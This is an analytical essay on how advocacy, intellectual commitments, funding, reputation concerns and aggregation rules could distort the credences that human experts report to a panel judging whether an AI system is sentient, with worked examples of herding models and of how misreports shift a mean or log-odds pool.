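Animal advocates could favor or oppose a finding that AI systems are sentient. The philosopher Ned Block argues that views on which AI systems can be conscious are opposed to views on which simple animals can be. Someone who campaigns for insects or shrimp might therefore dislike a verdict that computation is what matters for consciousness. But Tobias Leenaert compares AI systems with farmed animals and argues that wrongly denying sentience is more dangerous than wrongly attributing it.

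The fear that AI welfare will draw public attention away from other causes looks premature. When Clearer Thinking asked 403 people in the United States about 16 concerns over AI, the suffering of AI systems came last by a substantial margin.

### Theorists who want to be right

A theorist with no cause to promote may still care a great deal about the verdict. The World Association of Medical Editors counts "intellectual passion" as a competing interest. *Conflict of interest in peer-reviewed medical journals* describes it as the tendency to favour positions one has already supported or perhaps even established.

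Theories of consciousness can make AI sentience seem more or less likely. Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that consciousness depends on slow electrical rhythms specific to living brains, which artificial hardware is unlikely to reproduce. Thomas Metzinger argues that consciousness does not need a complex model of the self or the world, and suggests that the bar for moral standing in artificial systems may be much lower than people expect.

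On a panel about a single product, theorists who tie consciousness to biology have more to lose than those who tie it to computation. Their view implies that no digital system is sentient, so any verdict in favour of sentience contradicts it. A computational theorist can accept a negative verdict on one chatbot by saying that it runs the wrong computations.

Such an interest probably biases a theorist's sincere beliefs more often than it makes her misreport them, but occasionally it leads to fraud. Van Beersel Krejcikova and colleagues recall the Australian obstetrician William McBride, who discovered that thalidomide causes birth defects. He became convinced that another drug, Debendox, caused them too, falsified data to prove it and lost his medical licence. Falsifying a credence would be much easier, because there are no laboratory records to check it against.

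Theorists can also have money at stake. The same review gives the example of a researcher who identifies a receptor that helps regulate cancer cells. She may come to believe strongly in its importance while her career, funding and future patent income also depend on it. A consciousness researcher whose theory supplied a panel's tests could expect similar career and funding benefits, but probably no patent income.

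### What 29 experts said about advocacy

Between February and April 2026, Lucius Caviola and Austin Smith interviewed 29 people about the governance of digital minds, mostly for about an hour each. They chose people whose work suggested useful views on the subject. The group consisted of nine philosophers, five legal scholars, five field-builders and non-profit professionals, four researchers in cognitive science or consciousness, four policy and governance professionals, and two researchers at AI laboratories.

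Caviola and Smith did not present their interview study as rigorous or representative. They didn't ask everyone the same questions, and they paraphrased and anonymised the answers. The interviewees were disproportionately involved in AI safety research in the United States and Britain. Each percentage or count covers only the interviewees who discussed that subject.

According to Will and colleagues' summary, most participants preferred quiet institution-building to public advocacy. Participants worried that the public would see campaigning for digital minds as part of the AI industry's hype, and that AI companies might oppose the campaign if they feared regulation. They also feared that people would see digital minds as a distraction from the "real" problems of AI governance, and that disputes with AI safety researchers would divide communities that otherwise agree. Almost all opposed legislation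 for now, partly because "crying wolf" could harm the field's credibility.

An advocate with these worries has reasons to avoid reporting a high credence for a commercial system. She may look like the developer's publicist, and if later evidence goes against her, the whole field may suffer. But a sentience panel attracts little public attention. Someone who thinks public campaigning would backfire might see a seat on one as a better way to advance the cause, and might feel freer to exaggerate in a confidential figure than in a public statement.

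The interviews also show that agreement within a small field can be weak evidence. All 25 people who discussed international expert coordination thought it looked robustly positive, and everyone who discussed field-building and research funding supported them. Many of these people could expect to take part in the coordination or apply for the funding. They may well be right, but a convener would learn more if people with nothing to gain agreed.

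### When a low credence meets a high stake

Two experts can inflate a figure for different reasons. Suppose Anna and Beth both have a credence of 0.05 that a system is sentient, and both report 0.40 to a panel with an action threshold of 0.2. Anna wants to advance the cause of AI welfare and knows that her figure is false. Beth, who has no campaign to advance, reports 0.40 to express her view that neglecting a sentient system would be so terrible that the panel should act even on a small chance of sentience.

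Beth has mixed up what she believes with what she thinks people should do. Let *p* be the probability that the system is sentient and *K* the cost of a precaution. Let *H* be the harm that the precaution would prevent if the system is sentient, measured in the same units as *K*. On a simple calculation of expected costs, the precaution is worth taking when

$$pH>K,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{K}{H}$$

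Suppose Beth thinks the harm would be fifty times the cost of the precaution. She should want a threshold of 1/50, or 0.02, and her real credence of 0.05 is above it. The panel's threshold of 0.2 makes sense only if the harm is about five times the cost. Beth therefore disagrees with the person who set the threshold about how the harm compares with the cost, and nothing she knows about the system justifies reporting 0.40 instead of 0.05.

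If the convener had already set a low threshold because neglect would be so costly, Beth's inflated report would count that cost twice. It would also spoil the figure for every other decision. Suppose the panel's client uses the aggregate to choose among several precautions, and that Beth herself would accept the thresholds below, which are invented for illustration:

| Precaution | Beth's threshold (*K*/*H*) | With her credence, 0.05 | With her report, 0.40 |
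|---|---|---|---|
| Test the system's welfare before release | 0.02 | Take it | Take it |
| Abandon an effective training method | 0.10 | Don't take it | Take it |
| Withdraw the system from sale | 0.30 | Don't take it | Take it |

If the client relied on her report alone, it would take two expensive steps that she opposes.

The same confusion can lower a figure. A safety researcher with a credence of 0.3 might report 0.05 because he fears that precautions would weaken human control. If he and Beth both let their policy views influence their reports, their figures would mainly reflect how they weigh the two kinds of error.

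Beth still has a reasonable case. Deciding whether a system is a sentience candidate already involves judging how bad neglect would be. If the form then requires a single probability, a member could reasonably wonder whether that number should reflect the same judgment.

Her credence may also be much vaguer than 0.05. Amanda Askell, who helped shape Claude's character at Anthropic, puts the probability that current AI is conscious somewhere between 1% and 70%. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a self-driving car that it would be equally reasonable to guess is conscious or not. Someone with a range as wide as Askell's has to choose a point in it to fill in the form. If the evidence doesn't favour any point, she could argue that she should choose the one that would do least damage if wrong. If a developer set the threshold without consulting her, her report may be her only means of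 objecting.

These arguments excuse an expert who has been asked a bad question more than one who hides her answer to it. Her colleagues will read 0.40 as her best estimate unless she tells them otherwise. A panel could ask each member for a range of credences and, separately, for the threshold she favours. Long and colleagues keep the two apart when they argue that a realistic possibility of sentience creates a responsibility to act, without claiming that sentience is likely. Separate questions would probably help Beth, who could then object to the threshold openly, but they would give Anna no reason to change her report.

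### Who pays for research on AI sentience

Longview's 2026 call, which closed on 24 July, offered research fellowships worth $55,000 to $150,000 a year for one or two years. It also offered initial grants for applied work, typically between $50,000 and $2 million, and stipends for people moving into the field. *Digital sentience funding opportunities* had announced the Digital Sentience Consortium in 2025, which Longview ran with two other funders, The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. According to Longview's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*, The Navigation Fund has since transferred this work to the Astera Institute.

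Longview says it prefers rigorous, open-minded approaches over advocacy for a particular viewpoint, and it lists false attributions of moral status among the risks. But it selects applicants partly for a demonstrated interest in digital minds. A scientist who considers the subject misguided is unlikely to apply, so the funding can shift the balance of opinion in the field even if no one changes their mind.

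Longview Philanthropy's plans overlap with the work of a sentience panel. Its call lists expert panels among possible topics for governance research, and a roster of experts among the communications projects sought. Longview's *Digital Sentience Fund*, which sought donors for about $2.5 million of vetted but unfunded projects, gives a book tour for Jonathan Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* as an example of public messaging. One funder could help to publicise Birch's sentience-candidate standard, train future panel members and pay for research on how to run a panel. Longview has stated no preferred credence, but a convener should still know about the overlap.

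Causes that compete for attention sometimes share a donor. A commenter in the forum discussion *An update from Good Ventures* lists wild animal welfare, invertebrate welfare and digital minds among the areas that this large foundation had stopped funding. According to the Digital Minds Newsletter, by the end of 2025 the foundation appeared open again to digital minds projects recommended by its adviser, Coefficient Giving. Brain research also has large funders. Astera plans to spend more than $600 million over a decade on research into how the brain produces conscious experience, cognition and intelligent behaviour. That could benefit theorists who doubt that computers can be conscious, although the programme is much broader than the question of computer consciousness.

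Developers pay for some of the work too. Anthropic supported an early project on which *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* was based. Kyle Fish, a co-author of the report, co-founded the research organisation Eleos AI before Anthropic hired him, as Transformer's *Anthropic has hired an 'AI welfare' researcher* describes. Eleos has since conducted external reviews of Anthropic's Claude models, including Claude Mythos.

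Anthropic also runs a four-month fellowship for safety researchers, which now includes mentors on model welfare. Fellows choose from projects pitched by the company's researchers and receive about $15,000 a month in computing resources. Over 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and Anthropic says that more than 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined it full-time. These figures cover the whole programme, so the share for welfare fellows could be different. A panel member who hopes for a job at Anthropic has a financial interest even if the company has never paid her.

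### Is an intellectual interest a conflict at all?

In 2005 a Scottish judge ruled against a smoker who had sued Imperial Tobacco. He considered the company's well-paid expert witnesses less biased than the smoker's unpaid ones, who had devoted their careers to the research. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, use the case to introduce the view, which they reject, that beliefs and commitments can threaten judgment as much as money can.

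Bero and Grundy agree that scientists' values and training affect their work. But every scientist has such interests, and if all of them count as conflicts, conflicts seem so common that institutions give up managing the financial ones. Excluding people for their convictions also unfairly favors those who merely claim to be neutral. Bero and Grundy offer three rules of thumb for identifying a real conflict: the person could in theory get rid of it, it biases judgment in a consistent direction, and its influence can spread well beyond that person. On their account, personal relationships can qualify, but a scientist's theoretical commitments don't.

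Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2017), in *The dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine*, reply that this only removes the problem by definition. They argue that an intellectual interest can compete with a professional duty just as money can, and that it isn't harmless just because it is hard to remove. They cite the Tuskegee study, in which researchers sacrificed the health of African-American men to learn about the long-term effects of untreated syphilis. They also dispute the claim that such interests have only a local influence, citing religious beliefs about embryos, which impeded stem cell research in many countries.

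These examples show that non-financial motives can do great harm, but not how often they distort an expert's judgment. Van Beersel Krejcikova and colleagues found few studies of this, mostly observational and rarely replicated, whereas numerous studies link financial conflicts to favourable conclusions. The difference may be partly because non-financial interests are harder for researchers to count. In one sample of 200 clinical trials, 57% disclosed financial interests and only 4% disclosed non-financial ones, possibly because authors are less used to reporting the latter.

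Bero and Grundy's rules give odd results when applied to an AI sentience panel:

| Rule of thumb | Shareholder in a developer | Consciousness theorist | Director of an advocacy group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could she get rid of the interest? | Yes, by selling | No | She could resign but keep her beliefs |
| Can others predict which way it pushes? | Often not | Usually, from her papers | Usually, from her campaigns |
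| Can its influence spread? | Yes, if the company funds research | Less easily | Yes, if the group funds or trains others |

The second rule distinguishes financial interests from beliefs less well on AI sentience panels than in medicine, because AI developers can want either verdict, while a theorist's publications often show which way she will lean. Bero and Grundy could answer that theorists don't all lean the same way, so a mixed panel would balance them. That is a good reason to appoint people who disagree, but the panel won't be balanced if the convener picks five theorists from the same school.

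A broad definition of conflict is also a problem because it can disqualify too many people. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes medical guidelines, defines personal non-pecuniary interests broadly. According to *Managing Conflicts of Interest*, they include a clear opinion reached as the conclusion of a research project, a public statement that others could reasonably see as prejudicial, and office in an advocacy group with a direct interest in the matter. Nearly every competent member of a panel on AI sentience would have at least one of these interests, so a rule that excluded everyone who had one would leave the panel to people who had never thought hard about the question.

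The convener could instead count only opinions about the system under review. Dawkins would then have an interest in a panel on Claude, but a theorist who had never written about Claude would not. This rule isn't neutral either, because someone who has published the view that no digital computer can be conscious has taken a position on Claude and every other chatbot, whereas the view that some computers could be conscious doesn't settle whether any particular system is. Excluding people under this rule would remove more sceptics than sympathisers and probably raise the panel's aggregate credence. Bero and Grundy describe a similar imbalance at the US Food and Drug Administration, citing an analysis in which every recusal for an intellectual conflict led to a decision that favoured industry.

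Their own proposal for a grant committee would suit a sentience panel better. Prospective members write a statement of their views and how these might affect their judgment, and the organisers choose people with contrasting positions and publish a summary. Wiersma and colleagues could accept much of this, since they suggest discussion or limits on voting as alternatives to recusal. The two sides would still disagree about the theorist's status, because Wiersma and colleagues think her commitment to a theory could be a conflict that the panel has to manage, even if every other member has one too.

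## Reputation and what experts will say in public

A panel member who doesn't care what the panel decides may still care what her colleagues think of the credence she reports. She may hope for a better post or an invitation to the next panel, or dislike looking foolish. Economists call this a career concern, and their models show when it leads an expert to hide what she knows and when it leads her to overstate it.

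### Copying the previous speaker

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, asked why managers sometimes imitate each other's investments and ignore their own evidence. In their model, two managers decide one after the other whether to invest, and each has some private evidence about whether the investment will pay off. This evidence is informative if the manager is able and only noise otherwise. Nobody, including the managers, knows who is able. Once the outcome is known, employers in the labour market use it and both decisions to revise their opinion of each manager.

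Suppose the two managers sit on a sentience panel. The first says the system is not sentient, but the second has evidence that it is. In this model, able experts tend to see the same evidence, so open disagreement makes both panelists look less able. The second can avoid this by agreeing with the first. If they both turn out wrong, she shares the blame, and people may conclude that the evidence would have misled anyone.

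Scharfstein and Stein thought copying would occur only if able experts' evidence was correlated in this way. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that it usually occurs even when the experts' evidence is independent. After hearing the first expert, the second thinks her own contrary evidence is more likely to be mistaken, so she expects to look wrong if she reveals it. If enough experts speak in turn, one is certain to start copying. A panel whose members speak in turn could therefore lose the later speakers' evidence, even if its members come from different disciplines.

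### Shading towards the expected answer

An expert can also conform without hearing anyone else speak. Suppose the field starts with a shared credence of 0.2 that a system is sentient. Half of its experts are able, and their evidence points the right way 90% of the time. The other half's evidence does so only 50% of the time. An expert who doesn't know which half she belongs to should expect hers to do so 70% of the time. Her credence should rise to 0.37 if the evidence favours sentience and fall to 0.10 if it doesn't.

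Let $\alpha$ be the starting credence and $\pi$ the probability that an expert's evidence points the right way. In the symmetric version of the model, Ottaviani and Sørensen found that an expert who cares only about her reputation will reveal her evidence if

$$1-\pi\le\alpha\le\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is 0.7, so the starting credence would have to lie between 0.3 and 0.7. If it is 0.2, an expert whose evidence favours sentience has a credence of 0.37, so she still thinks the system probably isn't sentient. She expects that reporting 0.37 would make her look like someone with bad evidence, so she reports 0.10 instead. If the action threshold were also 0.2, a panel of such experts would not reach it, whatever evidence they had.

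This calculation assumes that everyone eventually learns the truth. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi 2018) includes that assumption in the standard form of these models, but it doesn't hold for AI sentience. The table shows what happens without it. For an expert with evidence for sentience, the last two columns give the probability she can expect her audience to assign to her being able. The audience starts at 0.5 and takes reports at face value.

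| Starting credence | Does the truth come out? | If she reveals her evidence | If she hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Yes | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | No | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | Yes | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | No | 0.34 | 0.60 |

With a starting credence of 0.4, the expert is honest only if the truth will come out. If it never will, she does better by giving the answer people expect from an able expert. Even very strong evidence wouldn't change this, because nobody could later discover that she was right. An audience that understood her incentives would then learn nothing from her report.

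Experts usually care about the truth as well as their reputation, so the distortion should be smaller in practice. If an expert's colleagues mostly expect AI systems to be sentient, the same pressure would push the expert's reported credence up instead of down.

The same two economists later studied a more general model, in which experts could receive evidence of many strengths. Valsecchi explains that even in the most informative outcome of that model, experts send at most two distinct messages. They can convey the direction of their evidence but not its strength. A panel that asks for credences to two decimal places may therefore learn little more than whether each member leans higher or lower than expected. Making experts compete for the best reputation doesn't help if their evidence is independent, because each then behaves as she would without rivals.

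### Exaggeration and the cost of changing one's mind

A contest with a prize for the closest forecast has the opposite effect. Panel members can't compete to predict whether a system is sentient, but they could compete to predict the median answer in the next survey of experts. Let $m$ be the estimate everyone starts with, $s$ the value an expert's own evidence suggests, and $\lambda$ the weight she gives that evidence. Her forecast is

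$$f=(1-\lambda)m+\lambda s$$

Suppose the last survey had a median of 20% and an expert's own enquiries point to 40%. If she thinks the two sources are equally reliable, her honest forecast is 30%. In a contest with many entrants and a prize for the closest forecast, she might submit 35%. A forecast further from the survey median is less likely to win, but if it does, she shares the prize with fewer people. In the version Valsecchi describes, with infinitely many experts, everyone gives too much weight to private evidence.

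Experts may also exaggerate when they know how able they are. In a model by Prendergast and Stole, an expert repeatedly decides how much to invest in a project as new evidence comes in. More able experts have more precise evidence and so should react to it more strongly. At first, everyone overreacts to look able. Later they become reluctant to react, because a large change would suggest that their earlier evidence was poor.

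However, changing one's mind doesn't always look bad. Valsecchi also describes a model by Li, in which able experts' evidence improves faster than that of other experts. An expert who contradicts her own first report may then look more able than one who repeats it.

An expert has less reason to distort her report when everyone already knows how good she is. Ban, Azar and Mansour (2017), in *The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions*, studied an expert of known quality who predicts a market price. The price eventually becomes public, and a formula rewards her for accuracy. In their model, her best strategy is to tell the truth and update her prediction whenever she learns something new.

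These results give a convener some idea of what to expect in different circumstances:

| Circumstances | Likely distortion |
|---|---|
| An expert is unsure of her ability and her audience expects a particular answer | She shades her report towards that answer |
| She speaks after others | She copies them |
| She knows her ability but her audience doesn't | She may exaggerate her evidence |
| She has already taken a public position | She may revise it too little |
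| The closest of many forecasts wins a prize | She exaggerates her evidence |
| Her ability is known, the truth comes out and a suitable formula rewards accuracy | None |

A sentience panel can't meet the conditions in the last row. Junior members are more likely to be unsure of their ability, so they will probably conform, while well-known theorists may exaggerate or stick to what they have already said. There is some evidence from finance that junior people conform. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) cites a study in which inexperienced equity analysts strayed less from consensus forecasts than those with at least three years' forecasting experience.

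### What consciousness researchers risk

Consciousness researchers have good reason to think an unpopular position could damage their reputation. Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with the way a physical system's parts act on each other as a unified whole. In September 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called the theory pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that had presented it as a leading theory, and said that experiments had not tested its central claims. They also worried about the consequences if the public accepted the theory, including for the debate over AI sentience.

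*Nature Neuroscience* published an exchange on the dispute in 2025. Critics argued in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* that the theory's core claims are untestable even in principle. Tononi and his colleagues replied that the two sides were working from different paradigms. In a third article, Alex Gomez-Marin and Anil Seth argued for moving beyond such labels.

The letter is strong evidence that a theorist can face collective public condemnation, but it doesn't show that anyone lost a job or changed a stated credence because of it. Researchers also need to be free to call a theory untestable if they think it is. Still, a young scientist who found the theory convincing would have a reason not to say so on a panel.

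The theory implies that a conventional digital computer has almost no consciousness, whatever software it runs. One of its supporters would therefore report a credence close to zero that a chatbot is sentient. But she might not want to explain that figure to colleagues who consider the theory pseudoscience. This pressure could lead someone who doubts AI sentience to give a different reason for her figure or to report a more moderate credence.

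People who attribute sentience to an AI system have faced pressure too. In June 2022, Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Google put him on paid leave and dismissed him in July, saying he had persistently violated its employment and data security policies. It also called his claims wholly unfounded.

Lemoine had published conversations with the model, so Google's stated reason for dismissing him is plausible, and the case doesn't show that he was fired for his belief. Other employees could still have concluded that it was risky to say publicly that a model is sentient. The case is also four years old, and some developers now openly discuss their models' possible welfare.

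Experts may still not be saying all they think. Caviola and Saad found that the AI specialists in their 2025 survey underestimated their colleagues' figures, and offer professional pressure as one explanation.

### Scientists who have already taken sides

Some prominent scientists have taken opposite public positions this year. Richard Dawkins announced that Claude was conscious. Anil Seth argued in his essay *The Mythology of Conscious AI* (2026) that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation.

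If either of them joined a panel and reported a credence that conflicted with his earlier statement, readers would wonder which of his two judgments was poor. No later result could settle that question, whereas a new trial might settle one about a drug. Supporters who had quoted the first position might feel let down. A scientist who has published a view therefore has more to lose by revising it than a colleague who has never published one.

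None of this shows that Dawkins or Seth would misreport. Both have been famous for years, so a change of mind might damage their reputations less than a newcomer's. Prendergast and Stole's model predicts only that having taken a position makes it more damaging to revise one's view.

A convener could reduce the harm to members' reputations from revising a credence by asking them, before they see the evidence, which findings would change their credence and by roughly how much. A later revision would then look less like an admission of error, because the member had said she would make it. This would work only for findings that someone had anticipated.

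### Anonymous marks in figure skating

Hiding members' names might keep reputation from distorting their reports. Figure skating tried anonymity for a different reason. After vote-trading scandals at the 1998 and 2002 Winter Olympics, the International Skating Union stopped revealing which judge had given which mark. It hoped to break up deals between judges by making it impossible for a judge to check that her partner had kept a promise. But the change also prevented journalists and researchers from checking for biased judges.

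In *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, Eric Zitzewitz (2014) measured how much a skater gained from having a judge from her own country on the panel, because he couldn't identify individual judges' marks after the reforms. This compatriot-judge effect, which combines simple favouritism with the results of vote trading, increased slightly after the reforms.

The union changed other parts of its judging system at around the same time, so the increase may not be due to anonymity alone. The combined measure also can't show whether vote trading fell while favouritism rose. But the study doesn't support the hope that anonymity would make the marks fairer overall. In 2016 the union voted to end anonymous judging.

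Naming judges reduces bias only if the people who appoint them want fair marks. Biased judges were less likely to be selected for the Olympics in ski jumping, where a central body chose the judges, but more likely in figure skating, where national federations chose them. If developers and advocacy groups each nominated members to a sentience panel, publishing the members' names might similarly reward those most loyal to their nominators.

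Skating judges are fairly similar to partisan members of a sentience panel, because they score something that nobody can measure objectively and some of them want a particular result. They are a much less useful comparison for experts who only want to look competent. A panel member's leanings may also be harder to identify than those of a skating judge, whose nationality shows whom she might favour.

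### Public transcripts at the Federal Reserve

The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, moved in the opposite direction. Its Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates, and the committee's 19 members had believed staff erased the tapes of their meetings after writing the minutes. In October 1993, while the bank was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts. The bank soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones.

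The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication could reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Hansen and colleagues tested this by comparing what 19 members said in the four years before the change and the four years after it. For each meeting, they analysed members' prepared views of the economy separately from their responses to the chairman's proposal on interest rates.

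The policy discussion became more scripted. The average member made 15.7% fewer statements and asked 29.4% fewer questions, but spoke 29.9% more words. Members also used 44.6% more numbers. In the discussion of the economy, they used 53.2% more numbers.

Other things also changed in the 1990s, and the bank had begun lightly editing the transcripts, which may have removed some short remarks. Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. Newer members have shorter track records, so their reputations should depend more on what they say.

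In the policy discussion, newer members cut back their questions more than colleagues with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve. The difference was 52.1% of the average number of questions before the change, and the corresponding figure for statements was 33.7%. Newer members also kept more closely to their colleagues' topics and became less likely to use language associated with dissent. This last effect was small (3.5%) and not statistically significant when the researchers used an older measure of dissent based on reading the transcripts.

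The researchers repeated the comparison as if the change had happened in October 1990 and found almost no differences between newer and more experienced members. This makes it less likely that the later differences were part of an existing trend.

Publicity also seems to have had benefits. When newer members presented their views of the economy, they used more numbers and covered more topics than before, which suggests that they had prepared more thoroughly. Their colleagues, particularly Greenspan, also became more likely to take up the topics they raised. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity.

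That conclusion is less certain for a sentience panel. Central bankers know that later data on prices and jobs will show whether their forecasts were accurate, so they have a reason to prepare well. A member of a sentience panel might prepare just as hard, but she could also fill her report with citations that make a conventional figure look better supported. The study also measured what members talked about, not whether they made better decisions. The finding that newer members asked fewer questions probably does apply to a sentience panel, because it doesn't depend on anyone knowing the right answer.

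### When to publish names

Publishing members' names with their credences is better when interested parties have chosen the members, or when several members have a strong stake in the verdict. Outsiders can then compare each member's figures with her interests and with her reports on other systems. If the members have no such stake and mostly fear their colleagues' disapproval, anonymity is better. Even a well-run panel could include both a developer's consultant and a junior researcher who is afraid to disagree with her, so the convener may have to decide whether self-interest or fear of disapproval is the greater danger.

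Publishing names can also help someone who wants to corrupt a panel. If a developer has hinted at a job in return for a low credence, it can use a named report to check whether the member gave one. Secret ballots protect voters from similar pressure. Anonymity would weaken such a deal, but would also make it harder for outsiders to notice a suspicious credence.

One compromise is to show members' names to an auditor but not to the public. Members could submit their first credences in writing, all at the same time, before any discussion, so that nobody could copy an earlier speaker. The auditor, who would have no ties to the developer, would see who had reported what and could question a member whose figures always favoured her employer. The public would see every credence and the reasons for it.

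This arrangement relies heavily on the auditor, and names may not stay secret for long. The field is small, and a reader who knows its theories could probably work out which of seven panel members wrote which reasons. The convener could publish only short summaries of the reasons, but outsiders would then find it harder to judge whether the credences made sense. Ignoring extreme credences when combining them would limit a hidden partisan's influence, but it could also discard a credence that an honest member based on unusual evidence.

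Delayed publication works best against temporary pressure. If a member fears a developer's reaction during a product launch, the panel could withhold names until the launch is over and the decision about precautions has been made. Delay is less useful when members worry about their long-term careers. Federal Reserve officials changed how they spoke even though nobody outside would read the transcripts for five years. A long delay would also leave a partisan member's reported credence unchecked while it was affecting decisions.

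Whatever rule a panel chooses, members need to know it before they report and trust that it won't change. The Federal Reserve published transcripts of meetings whose participants had believed no such record existed. An expert who suspects a panel might do the same has little reason to speak more freely when it promises her anonymity.

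## How one false credence moves the panel's result

An expert who misreports her credence may change a panel's verdict or have almost no effect on it, depending on her colleagues' credences, the direction of the misreport and the rule that combines the reports.

In an invented example, the nine experts on a panel have real credences of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25 that a system is sentient. Hannah has the highest credence, 0.25, Omar has the next highest, 0.15, and Lucy has the lowest, 0.01. The panel declares the system a sentience candidate if the mean of the reports is at least 0.10. If all nine report honestly, the mean is 0.082, which is below the threshold.

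### Moving the mean

Hannah can change the verdict by reporting 0.41 instead of 0.25, which brings the mean to exactly 0.10. If she reports 1, the mean rises to 0.166. Lucy has much less power to lower the mean. If she reports 0 instead of 0.01, it falls by only 0.001.

To see how far a member has to go, let $S$ be the sum of the other members' reports, $n$ the number of members and $T$ the mean she wants. Her report $r$ must satisfy

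$$\frac{r+S}{n}=T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=nT-S$$

For Hannah, $S$ is 0.49, so she needs 9 × 0.10 − 0.49 = 0.41. If $c$ is her real credence and $A$ is the mean when she reports it, then $S=nA-c$ and the formula becomes

$$r=c+n(T-A)$$

She has to exaggerate by $n$ times the distance between the honest mean and her target. On this panel, that is 0.16 for every member.

Reports can't go below 0 or above 1, so a member with credence $c$ on a panel of $n$ can misreport to raise the mean by at most $(1-c)/n$ or lower it by at most $c/n$. A member with a credence of 0.05 can therefore raise the mean up to nineteen times as much as they can lower it.

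| Real credence | Report that brings the mean to 0.10 | Most she can raise the mean | Most she can lower the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (Lucy) | 0.17 | 0.110 | 0.001 |
| 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.109 | 0.002 |
| 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.108 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 (two experts) | 0.21 | 0.106 | 0.006 |
| 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.102 | 0.009 |
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.100 | 0.011 |
| 0.15 (Omar) | 0.31 | 0.094 | 0.017 |
| 0.25 (Hannah) | 0.41 | 0.083 | 0.028 |

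Any of the nine members could, by misreporting a credence, raise the mean by the 0.018 needed to cross the panel's threshold, but only Hannah could lower it by that much. If most members had credences near 1, people who wanted a lower figure would have the advantage instead.

In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton complained that averaging gives cranks voting power "in proportion to their crankiness" (quoted in Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019, *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*). On a panel with mostly low credences, a crank who reports a high credence moves the average far more than one who reports a low credence.

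On a small panel with a low threshold, one member can also trigger precautions alone. A report of 1 adds $1/n$ to the mean whatever the others report, which is 0.111 on a panel of nine. If Hannah reports 1, the mean can't fall below 0.10 even if her eight colleagues all report 0. The same applies to any panel with no more than $1/T$ members, where $T$ is now the action threshold, so the limit is ten members for a threshold of 0.10 and five for 0.20. A convener who sets a low threshold out of caution may be giving every member this power.

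Adding members would only partly help. If the panel had eighteen members, two with each of the nine credences, one member could no longer guarantee the verdict by reporting 1. But the honest mean would still be 0.082, and Hannah could still reach the threshold by reporting 0.57.

### Moving the log-odds pool

If the same nine experts report honestly and the panel uses the log-odds pool, the result is about 0.057. A member who wants to move it has to change her odds, not her probability. Write $o$ for her honest odds, $o_A$ for the odds of the honest pool and $o_T$ for the odds of her target. The pool averages logarithms, so her log-odds must change by $n$ times the gap between the pool and the target. The odds she needs to report are therefore

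$$o'=o\left(\frac{o_T}{o_A}\right)^{n}$$

Hannah's honest odds are one to three. To bring the pooled credence to 0.10, she would have to report odds of about 86 to one, a credence of 0.988, whereas under the mean she only had to report 0.41.

Lucy, however, becomes much more powerful. The table shows what each of them can do if everyone else is honest.

| Report | Mean | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|
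| Everyone honest | 0.082 | 0.057 |
| Lucy reports 0.001 | 0.081 | 0.044 |
| Lucy reports 0.0001 | 0.081 | 0.035 |
| Lucy reports 0 | 0.081 | 0 |
| Hannah reports 0.41 | 0.100 | 0.061 |
| Hannah reports 0.99 | 0.164 | 0.101 |
| Hannah reports 0.999 | 0.165 | 0.127 |
| Hannah reports 1 | 0.166 | 1 |

Moving a credence from 0.99 to 0.999, or from 0.001 to 0.0001, barely affects the mean but shifts the log-odds pool substantially. Few people could say whether their credence in a chatbot's sentience was one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, so even an honest member may shift the pool by picking one of these figures more or less at random.

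The logarithm of zero is undefined, but the pool can also be computed without logarithms, by multiplying the nine experts' odds together, taking the ninth root and converting the result back to a probability. A single 0 makes the product 0, so Lucy can veto any finding of sentience. A single 1 makes the pooled probability 1, and if one member reports 0 and another reports 1, the pool is undefined.

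The argument for letting one report of 0 or 1 decide the result assumes experts like those in *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018), who start from the same probability, receive different evidence, update correctly and report honestly. If such an expert reports 0 or 1, she is certain to be right, so everyone else should adopt her figure. But members of a sentience panel start from different theories of consciousness, and some may not be honest, so a report of 0 could mean that a member's theory rules out digital minds, or that she wants to block the verdict.

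### When every member responds

So far only one person has misreported at a time. Now suppose that all nine are willing to, and that each wants the mean to equal their own credence. They want this because they think they are right, even without a financial interest or a cause to promote.

Hannah wants a mean of 0.25. The formula gives a report of 1.76, which isn't possible, so she reports 1 and the mean rises to 0.166. That is a little high for Omar, who lowers his report from 0.15 to 0.01 and brings the mean to 0.15. The other seven have credences of 0.10 or less, so they all report 0, and the mean falls to 0.112. That is too low for Omar, so he raises his report to 0.35, and the mean returns to 0.15.

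No member can now get a result they prefer by changing only their own report, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Omar has exactly the mean he wants. Hannah would like a higher one but has already reported 1, and the other seven would like a lower one but have already reported 0. The panel's mean has risen from 0.082 to 0.15 and the panel declares the system a sentience candidate, though nobody has changed their mind and six of the nine members have credences below the threshold.

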